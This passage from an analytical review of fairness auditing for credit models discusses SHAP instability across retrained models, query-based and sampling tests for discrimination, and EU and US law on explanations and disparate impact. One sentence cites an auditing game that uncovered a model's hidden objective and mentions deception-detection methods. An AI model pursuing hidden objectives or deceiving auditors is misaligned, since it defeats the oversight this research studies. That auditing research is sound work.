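where s² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. Take s = 1, a correlation of 0.9 and a true difference of 0.20. With 200 people in the training data, about 26% of regressions on fresh samples would put the effects in the wrong order, compared with about 2% with 2,000 people. A difference of 0.20 can therefore be too small in one dataset and ample in another.

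### How often rankings flip in real data

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the usual order of any such pair. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

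They call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair that is just over the threshold for instability. But the survey can also overestimate instability. A pair whose order actually reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one made the dataset count as unstable. This may partly explain why datasets with more features did so much worse. The survey also counted even pairs of features that barely affect the predictions, and it did not look for proxies.

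Correlation between two features is not enough to make the order of their importance unstable. In data on breast tumours, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, while two features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance had a flip rate of 2%. In a set of 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American lender, no correlated pair was unstable. One of those pairs, age and the length of an applicant's credit history, is directly relevant to discrimination. The two had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and retraining did not change their order.

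One example is a simulation of adverse-action notices, in which American lenders tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. The simulation used 10,000 applications with five correlated measures of income: salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity. Across 25 retrained models, the top reason varied for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The most common change was between salary and bonus.

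That figure seems to count any disagreement among the 25 models, in which case two given models would disagree less often. It also depends on the simulation. The correlation in this one was 0.7, but in a different simulation in the same paper, the top reason never changed at correlations from 0.5 to 0.7 and changed in 28% of cases at 0.9. A change from "low salary" to "low bonus" also has little to do with discrimination. The instability would matter more to a fairness audit if the reason in the notice changed from income to district.

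### Both audits can be right

These flip rates compare different models. Two auditors who compute exact SHAP values for the same model, with the same baseline and the same applicants, will get the same ranking. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the set of models that training could produce, not a single deployed model. When they turned off XGBoost's random sampling and trained 50 models on the same data, all 50 gave identical rankings. The rankings differed again when they trained each model on a different 80% of the data.

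Approximate SHAP values can differ even for one model, but this is a smaller problem than the variation between retrained models. When the values for one neural network trained on the tumour data were recomputed 20 times with different background samples, 11% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Larger samples reduced this share to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, it was 87%.

The paper nevertheless claims, mistakenly, that the random seed of the training run, not the model's real use of the protected attribute, determines what an audit finds. If district prosperity rises by 1 and income stays the same, the score rises by 0.6 in f and only 0.4 in f′. An auditor who flags district in f but not in f′ has therefore described both models correctly. She would be wrong only if she audited f and assumed that the result still held after the lender retrained it.

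This limit is much weaker than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that an attribution can fail to reveal how the audited model behaves. The theorem of Caraker and his co-authors takes each model's attributions as given and concerns whether a ranking carries over from one model to the next. Interventional SHAP is both complete and linear, although Caraker and his co-authors describe the Bilodeau theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

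The audit rule also does not measure fairness. Suppose group 0 averages 1.0 higher than group 1 on district prosperity and 0.8 higher on income. A third model gives district prosperity a weight of 0.02 and income a weight of 0.01, and its only other input is existing debt, which has the same average in both groups.

| Model | Does the rule flag district? | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.6 × district + 0.4 × income | Yes | 0.92 |
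| f′ = 0.4 × district + 0.6 × income | No | 0.88 |
| 0.02 × district + 0.01 × income + debt | Yes | 0.028 |

The rule treats f and f′ differently even though their demographic parity gaps are almost the same. It also flags the model with by far the smallest gap. An auditor could make this rule perfectly stable and still learn very little from it about how the lender treats the two groups.

### Averaging over 25 models

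Caraker and colleagues propose to train about 25 models independently and average each feature's importance over them, a method they call DASH. The lender goes on using a single model, and only the explanation changes. If M models go into each average, the standard deviation of the difference between two features falls from σ to σ/√M, and the probability of a reversal becomes

Φ(−Δ√M/σ)

To bring this down to 5%, M must be at least 2.71σ²/Δ². So 25 models are enough if the average difference is at least a third of its standard deviation. If the average difference is zero, no number of models is enough. The method therefore tests whether the average difference is statistically significant and reports a tie if it isn't.

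Averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 48% to under 1% in one set of simulations, and from 19% to 4% in another. For the worst pair in the tumour data, the rate fell only from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. The formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50, but only 50 models were available, so there was probably no second average to compare with the first.

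A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that the remedy raised a measure of stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on the tumour data and from 0.840 to 0.964 on superconductor data. In the same paper, one large model with as many trees as the whole collection gave less reproducible attributions than an ordinary single model. This suggests that averaging works because the models are independent, not because there are more trees.

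The average is useful for judging a training procedure. If a lender has not yet chosen a model, a tie between district and income means that the data do not determine which one to rely on, and that the lender may be able to avoid district with little loss of accuracy.

An average over 25 models cannot certify the deployed model, however, because applicants face only that one. Suppose that 24 of the models ignore sex, while the one the lender deploys gives it an importance of 0.5. The average importance of sex is then 0.02. An auditor who relied on that number would pass a model that discriminates, even though the average is exact. The auditor could also fail a deployed model that ignores sex, if most of the others use it. Caraker and colleagues advise anyone debugging a deployed model to report its own SHAP values as well, with a warning that they may change after retraining.

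The differences that averaging removes can be useful. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) treats explanations as a way to tell equally accurate models apart and choose which one to deploy, but stresses that the explanations themselves need evaluation. A lender that wants to rely less on district should choose f′ over f, and the separate SHAP values for district, 0.32 for f′ and 0.48 for f, identify the right model. Averaged over the two models, district and income both get 0.40.

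## Which changes of assumption make a reliable test possible?

The theorems so far mostly concern an auditor who must infer everything from explanations. If she can also query the model, count decisions or rely on a known fact about the kind of model the lender uses, reliable tests become possible, and some take little work. With 299 pairs of queries, for example, she can certify that switching an applicant's group changes no more than 1% of a lender's decisions. Counterfactual fairness is harder to test because it requires a causal model of the applicants, which access to the lender's software cannot replace.

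### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues follow their impossibility theorem with a test that works. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether an applicant's score changes as one feature rises by up to r, and she knows that the score never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. The null hypothesis is that the score stays constant, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. She queries the model at n random points in the range and rejects the null hypothesis if any score differs from the applicant's own.

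If the score is constant, no query can differ, so the specificity is 1. If it changes by ε at some point, it must also differ from the applicant's score everywhere within ε/L of that point, because it cannot return any faster. A random query lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lr), so

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lr))ⁿ

With L = 1, r = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five queries have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding it. Specificity and sensitivity then sum to 1.92, while the sum cannot exceed 1 for a test based on one complete and linear attribution. The improvement comes from the queries and not from the limit L, since Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem also holds for models with such a limit.

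The formula is slightly optimistic. If the score changes only at the far end of the range, half of the stretch lies outside it, and five random queries have a 67% chance of success. But the auditor can choose where to query. Three queries, at distances of 0.009, 0.025 and 0.041 from the applicant, will find any change of this size, because every point in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them.

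Testing many features together takes many more queries. For ten features, a random query succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and requires about 22,000 for 90%. If the score changes only in a corner of the ten-dimensional range, random testing would need about 22 million queries, while a grid with three values per feature finds the change with 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every such test needs exponentially more queries as the number of features grows.

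The auditor must also know L. If the score could change 100 times as fast, five random queries would have only a 2% chance of finding the change.

A protected attribute with two values is much easier to test, because the auditor can try both. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses a baseline test that works for models of any complexity. It queries random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest and looks for a pair with different decisions. For example, a lender's auditor can submit each of a random sample of applicants twice, once for each group, and fail the lender if any decision changes. A model that ignores group always passes. If switching group would change the decision for more than 1% of applicants, the model has less than a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of passing a test on 299 random applicants, so the test is a certificate in the full sense.

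This test shows only that the lender hardly uses group. The lender who approves applicants from the west of the city and refuses those from the east passes, because its model never uses group. To catch this lender, the auditor can keep an applicant's income and debt and replace both her group and her district with those of another random applicant. About half of these swaps change the lender's decision, so five pairs expose it with 97% probability. A lender who passes a larger test of this kind decides almost entirely on income and debt, and so counts them the same way for both groups. This is a strict form of procedural fairness, since even a lender with a good reason to use district would fail.

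### Counting decisions

Demographic parity requires no edited inputs, only the decisions and group labels of a random sample from the deployment population. If the sample contains n people from each group, with acceptance rates p₀ and p₁, the 95% margin of error for the gap is approximately

1.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n )

With 1,000 people from each group and acceptance rates near one half, the margin is 4.4 percentage points. This margin does not depend on the number of features or the complexity of the model.

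Certification requires a larger sample than this. Suppose the audit must pass a lender with no gap 95% of the time and fail a lender with a gap of more than 5 points 95% of the time. By the same approximation, it needs about 2,600 people from each group. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) avoids the approximation with a cautious bound on the chance of a wrong verdict, which is at most 4e^(−2mη²), where m is the number of people sampled from the smaller group and 4η is the distance between the gap that must pass and the gap that must fail. When that distance is 5 points, the bound requires about 14,000 people from each group. The paper builds this test into a cryptographic protocol whose guarantee holds even if the lender misbehaves.

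Small groups are the main practical obstacle to a reliable test. One comparison in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), of error rates by race among diabetes patients, uses 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If both error rates are near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 23 percentage points.

Verdicts are also less reliable when the gap is close to the legal limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, let the auditor examine one decision at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. At each step, the auditor compares how likely the data are under the best-fitting acceptance rates within the limit and under the best-fitting rates outside it. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the auditor has seen 1,000 people from each group. If the lender approved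 half of each group, the data are about 12 times as likely under the rates within the limit. If the measured gap is 4 points, they are only 1.1 times as likely, and the audit has to continue. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of models near the limit often ended without a verdict. *Same Model, Different People* reran audits under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. For 17 of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, sampling error alone could have put the gap on either side of the limit. Six of those 17 verdicts changed, and none of the other 43 did.

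To test equalized odds, the auditor must also know which applicants would have repaid. *P2NIA* (2025) calls access to such labels "a strong assumption". Testing equalized odds also shrinks the sample, since each comparison uses only the applicants with one outcome. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among applicants who would repay, needed many more queries than audits of demographic parity.

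Access to scores can sometimes shorten an audit of demographic parity, but the auditor then compares average scores instead of approval rates, and the two tests can give different results. The lender with the two-feature model, for example, had equal approval rates but unequal average scores.

Counting decisions by group cannot establish counterfactual or procedural fairness. If half of each group earns a high income, a lender who approves high earners from group 0 and low earners from group 1 approves as many people in each group as a lender who approves all high earners. An auditor can distinguish the two with one pair of queries that differ only in the applicant's group, because switching the group always reverses the first lender's decision but never the second's. The auditor would learn nothing about the east–west lender this way and would have to count decisions, so an auditor who can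 use both methods should do so.

### Knowing what kind of model it is

If the auditor knows that a model is linear, one gradient or one set of interventional SHAP values is usually enough to recover its weights. But Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become uninformative if the score may depart from a straight line by any amount, however small. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to the score 0.5 + 0.3x changes no score by more than 0.001, but the slope now varies between −0.7 and 1.3. Interventional SHAP values change much less. If two models never differ by more than ε, no v(S) differs by more than ε, so no share differs by more than 2ε, or 0.002 here. SHAP is therefore the better guide when the auditor knows that the model is almost linear but its slope may change quickly, whereas gradients were better when she knew that the slope changed slowly.

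Yadav and colleagues consider a different type of explanation, the counterfactual, which gives the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. They prove that one counterfactual explanation is enough to establish, with no chance of error, whether a linear classifier uses a given feature.

Suppose a lender approves applicants for whom 3x₁ + 4x₂ + wA is at least 10, where A is group membership and w is the weight the auditor wants to know about. An applicant in group 1 has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. If w is zero, she has 5 points and needs 5 more. The shortest route to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature moves in proportion to its weight, and the nearest approval is at

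(1, 0.5, 1) + 5 × (3, 4, 0)/25 = (1.6, 1.3, 1)

Her group, A, stays the same in the nearest approved input, which proves that w is zero. Any other weight would make the nearest approval change A, if only by a fraction. The proof therefore requires a search over all numerical inputs, including fractional values of A. Some counterfactual software instead suggests only changes that applicants can make. If it holds sex and race fixed, the change in them is zero whether or not the model uses them.

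Anchors do much worse in theory. An anchor is a region around the applicant in which all or most people receive the same decision as she does. In the worst case that Yadav and colleagues consider, the region contains only multiples of the applicant's features. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives all of those points the same decision anyway, so the anchor adds no information beyond the decision. Typical anchors were more useful on census data, where they cut the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy by more than half.

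For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path from the root to the applicant's decision. An auditor who follows these paths needs at most about as many queries as the tree has nodes. In experiments, Yadav and colleagues needed far fewer on average:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Queries with path explanations | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, depth 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
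| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

But every tree in the experiment used the feature in question, so these figures show only how much work it takes to detect its use. An auditor has to follow every path to certify that a tree never uses sex, and so saves no work.

Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual is informative however complex the model is, provided it is provably the nearest one. Everyone closer to the applicant than that point must receive the same decision as she does. If switching group counts as a distance of 1 and the nearest different decision is 1.5 away, switching her group cannot change her decision. But software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that none is nearer. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual without this guarantee is uninformative if the model may be any continuous function or a tree of any depth.

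### Checking explanations against one another

These tests assume that the lender answers truthfully. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether an auditor could check a lender's explanations by collecting many of them, along with the decisions they explain. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region around the applicant in which the rule is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions. Anchors and gradients fit this description, and LIME roughly fits it. The auditor can then check whether one applicant's rule predicts the decisions for other applicants in that applicant's region.

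But there may be no other applicants in her region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of the population, the auditor needs a sample of roughly 1/λ people to expect even one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method that uses a sample much smaller than 1/λ, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the method has at least a one-in-three chance of misjudging how many explanations are inaccurate. They also give a method whose sample size grows only in proportion to 1/λ, so the audit is feasible when the regions are large.

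In models with many features, the regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which people lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear rule that is wrong about less than a sixth of its region can cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 10 features this is one person in 19,683, and with 20 features one in 1.2 billion. Demographic parity is much easier to audit, because 1,000 people per group are enough whether the model has 10 features or 500.

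SHAP falls outside this framework because it does not specify a region. Completeness lets the auditor easily check that the shares add up to the right total, but a lender can pass this check after shifting part of one feature's share to another. The high earner in group 1 had shares of 0.3 for income and −0.1 for group. A lender who reported 0.2 and 0 instead would pass, since both pairs add up to 0.2.

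Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a successful check would be necessary for trust but not sufficient. For example, a rule based on a perfect proxy can reproduce every decision of a lender who uses group membership. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

Yadav and colleagues advise an auditor who distrusts the lender to skip the anchors and use random pairs, which require fewer samples. By their bound, checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples, while about 300 random pairs are enough to detect a feature that matters in 1% of pairs.

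### Weights, training data and a causal model

*Access Denied* (2025) sets out the usual levels of access. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box auditor has full access to the model, including its weights, and a grey-box auditor has something in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, methods and internal evaluations.

An auditor who has the weights can run the model herself. This removes a risk in every query-based test, that the lender answers the auditor from a different model than the one it uses on applicants. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor cannot detect this from the answers, and suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) has the auditor disregard everything a provider publishes about its system and rely only on the answers to her own queries. This protects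 her against false documentation, but not against a provider that recognises her queries and treats them differently.

Weights also provide facts that other tests depend on, such as the depth of a tree or the limit L. For a network of rectified linear units, the auditor can calculate how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, then multiply the results to bound L. If each of three layers can at most double a change, L is at most 8. In the earlier example with r = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, about 20 evenly spaced queries would then be enough. The true limit is often much lower, so this method can require more queries than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

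Recent evidence on the value of this access mostly concerns problems other than discrimination. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. It also cites a comparison in which methods for detecting deception did only slightly better with access to the model's internals.

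Data on the applicants can matter as much as the model's weights. *P2NIA* points out that every measure of group fairness requires access to the distribution of inputs and to the protected attribute, which outside auditors often lack. Training data can supply both if the people in it resemble the deployment population. An auditor can also use training data to project gradients onto the data surface or to average attributions over retrained models, but neither method can certify the deployed model.

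A causal model adds something that neither weights nor data contain. In the insurance example, the preference for red cars was X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is race. Take a driver with X = 1 and A = 1. The causal model implies that U = 0, so in the other group she would have had A = 0 and X = 0. The auditor submits both versions of her to each insurer. If she changes only A, the verdicts come out the wrong way round:

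| Insurer's score | As she is | Only A changed | A and its effect on X changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (counterfactually unfair) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X − A (counterfactually fair) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the causal model, the auditor can repeat the test on 299 random drivers and get the same kind of guarantee as when she changed only each driver's group. That guarantee depends on the causal model being correct, and the salary example showed that the data may not determine which causal model is correct. A careful auditor would run the test under every causal model she considers plausible, and certify the audited model only if it passes every test.

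### Designing the explanation for the question

A regulator who cannot get more access can ask for a different explanation. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a lender who wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible and a regulator who shares that goal but also dislikes gaps between groups in average scores. The regulator cannot process the whole model, so she sees only a linear regression of the scores on a few variables. She can dictate its coefficients, and the lender chooses everything else. She must decide which variables the regression should contain.

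Let q be the majority group's share of applicants, g(x) the probability that someone with features x belongs to it, and c the strength of the regulator's dislike of gaps. The regulator's ideal score is then the lender's ideal score minus

c × ( g(x) − q ) / ( 2q(1 − q) )

The regulator and the lender therefore disagree about an applicant only to the extent that her features make her more or less likely than average to belong to the majority. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove that the regression should contain the variables that best predict group membership rather than those that best summarise the score.

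Suppose a lender's score is 0.2 + 0.5h + 0.2W, where h is 1 for a high income and W is 1 for living in the west. Income is unrelated to group and district, while 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in the west. If the regression can contain only one variable, income gives the best summary of the scores, but its coefficient of 0.5 reveals nothing about the groups. District gives a worse summary with a coefficient of 0.2, and from this the regulator can calculate the gap in average scores exactly:

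0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12

The calculation is exact because district contains all the information about group that the applicants' features provide, so the rest of the score is uncorrelated with group. An explanation designed for a fairness question can therefore answer it. If the regulator may use group membership itself as the variable, the ideal explanation for this purpose is its coefficient, which equals the gap in average scores that an auditor could have measured without any explanation.

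Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files, using a model with more than 500 features. The unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Regulation based on a general-purpose summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and regulation based on the targeted one reduced it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a simple linear model reduced the gap only to 3.5 points and made the predictions considerably worse.

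These results assume that the lender does not want to discriminate and that the regulator knows the distribution of the data. A lender who wanted to favour one group could do so through the part of the score that the regression leaves out. For example, it could give both groups the same average score but spread out one group's scores so that only its members reach the cut-off. The regulator would need to count approvals to notice this.

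### What suffices for each notion of fairness

| Notion of fairness | Access | Assumptions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions and group labels for a random sample | The sample comes from the deployment population | Compare acceptance rates |
| Equalized odds | The same, and who would repay | Repayment is known or can be estimated for refused applicants too | Compare acceptance rates among those who would repay and among those who would default |
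| Not using a protected attribute with two values | Queries with edited inputs | The answers come from the deployed model | Switch the attribute for random applicants |
| Not using a protected attribute with many values, such as age | Queries with edited inputs | The same, and a known limit on how fast the score can change | Query evenly spaced values for random applicants |
| Procedural fairness, as one rule for everyone with the same relevant features | Queries with edited inputs | The answers come from the deployed model, and someone has decided which features are relevant | Swap all the other features between random applicants |
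| Counterfactual fairness | Queries and a causal model | The answers come from the deployed model, and the causal model is correct | Change the attribute and everything it affects |
| Procedural fairness, as the same internal reasoning for both groups | At least the weights or code | An agreed definition of "the same reasoning" | No established test |

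## Does a legal duty to explain decisions establish non-discrimination?

Few refused applicants can query a lender's model or count its approvals by group. The law more often gives them a right to an explanation. But a duty to explain and a ban on discrimination are separate obligations, and a lender can meet one while breaking the other. The lender who approves applicants from the west of the city and refuses those from the east could truthfully tell everyone it refuses that the reason was their district, and its 60-point gap in approvals would remain. A lender who treated both groups identically but never gave reasons would break only the duty to explain.

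### Proving discrimination in the European Union

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers services offered to the public, including loans, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex discrimination. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, EU directives cover employment but not lending.

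If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender must prove that it did not discriminate.

For direct discrimination, the comparison matters most. Suppose the lender's score sets the interest rate. The obvious comparator for the high earner in group 1, who scored 0.6, is a high earner in group 0, who scored 0.8. If that comparator is also the baseline, SHAP attributes the whole −0.2 penalty to group, so an attribution can be used to test for direct discrimination when its baseline is the legal comparator. With other baselines, SHAP can attribute nothing to group even though the lender penalises her, as earlier examples showed.

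To show indirect discrimination, the claimant needs approval rates by group rather than the protected attribute's share of the attribution, since everyone may agree that the lender never used that attribute. The lender then needs to show that relying on district serves a legitimate aim, such as predicting repayment, and that a less harmful method would not achieve it. An attribution to district measures how much the model relied on it, but doesn't show whether that reliance was necessary.

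The Court of Justice considered a district of this kind in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters at least six metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination. No attribution could distinguish the two, because attributions describe how a model uses district, not why a company chose to include it.

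Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether the output of such methods could meet the legal definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They conclude that the methods are often useful but cannot guarantee the insights they generate, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fair outcomes. This is right, but for indirect discrimination the main reason is that even a perfectly reliable explanation of one decision would contain neither the comparison between groups nor the justification.

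A lack of transparency can also count against a company. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if employees cannot understand a pay system, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The burden again shifts because of a difference between group averages. If a court decided that a chart of SHAP values made such a system transparent, the employer might avoid this burden without showing anything about discrimination.

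### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as developers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most helpful explanation. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial setting, because the applicant may challenge the decision, and so it has no incentive to give her the most revealing explanation. The bank also selects the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data, which gives it many possible explanations to choose from.

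In their experiments, these choices could change the explanation substantially. For the same person and model, trained on census data, SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains. On German credit data, a single model yielded more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On medical data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient on whom the models agreed.

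Bordt and colleagues don't prove an impossibility theorem, and the argument here doesn't need one. The two-feature lender is enough, because the high earner's share for group could be negative or zero depending on the baseline. Both values are correct, so a lender who reports the zero has neither lied nor made a mistake. A regulator could remove much of the lender's freedom to choose among them by prescribing the method, its settings and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would still apply to the prescribed explanation if the method is complete and linear. The lender would also still choose the model, and Anders and colleagues proved that models with the same outputs on real data can have very different gradients.

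Bordt and colleagues overstate two of their conclusions. The first is that a complicated model has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. This is convincing for attribution shares, since no fact about the lender determines whether income deserves 0.3 or 0.2. But there is a definite answer to whether the model would have approved the same applicant with her group switched. The second is that explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model. This is fair for the explanations a lender supplies, and their advice to ignore those and measure the decisions directly is sound. But an examiner who picks her own baseline and computes her own attributions can still use them to decide what to test. Bordt and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that such tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs them.

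### The AI Act's two duties

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act protects the organisations that use a system, which the act calls deployers, not the people they make decisions about. The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people. SHAP values could help explain the output, but they could not replace the performance figures, which the provider has to measure for each group and which are closer to evidence of fairness.

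The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. These include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 86* gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems, and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

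Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's copy of *Article 113*, because the 2026 regulation did not postpone it. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers every such system now in use, so Article 86 may give applicants very little before December 2027.

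It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation often does. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. When she asked why, the company cited trade secrets. The Court of Justice required it to explain the procedure and principles that had produced her result. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

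An attribution could probably supply the "main elements" of a decision under Article 86, but it could not explain the system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed its output. It also would not be evidence of fairness. In the earlier job example, the explanation gave the applicant's group a share of zero, even though switching her group would have reversed the refusal. A statement of how different data would have changed the outcome would have revealed this if it covered her group.

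Other parts of the act are more useful for establishing discrimination. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender can therefore obtain the group labels it needs to compare approval rates. However, the article forbids passing these data to other parties, so it doesn't help an outside auditor who needs the same labels. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can request documentation about a system through the authority that supervises the market.

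### American notices of refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The act separately requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must state the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually considered. Telling the applicant only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

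The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for income and district and requires a total of 60 to pass.

| | Points for income | Points for district | Total |
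|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 21 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 33 | 32 | 65 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost 10 points on income and 1 on district, so the main reason is income. Compared with all applicants, she lost 3 points on income and 12 on district, so the main reason is district. For an additive model like this one, these differences equal the interventional SHAP shares for the two baselines. An attribution can therefore satisfy the duty, but the commentary lets the lender choose the baseline, which is the choice that worries Bordt and colleagues. A lender who doesn't want to mention district can lawfully compare her with people who just passed. Retraining can also change the main reason, as the simulated notices about salary and bonus showed.

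Neither notice is evidence of fairness, because neither shows how the lender treated similar applicants in the other group or whether the points for district are justified. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is also unlikely to help the applicant, so an otherwise accurate notice could omit a smaller effect of group.

Regulation B leaves less choice about the comparison group for age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger group it favours most. An attribution that uses this younger group as its baseline would be directly relevant to the rule. Using all applicants as the baseline could hide a violation.

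### Disparate impact after July 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is the unequal effect of a neutral policy. Courts usually test disparate impact in three steps. The claimant shows that a particular policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. Even if the defendant does, the claimant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

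The first step requires outcome data, such as approval rates by group. Attributions are more useful in the third step, because they help identify which features to change in the search for an alternative. But they cannot show that the alternative works, and dropping the features identified using attributions did little to improve fairness in the credit study by Blattner, Stark and colleagues.

Whether disparate impact counts as discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is now disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that the act does not cover disparate impact. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Bureau reasons that the words "on the basis of" do not refer to an action's effects. The rule's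 other main changes concern special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and lenders who discourage people from applying, not the notices of refusal.

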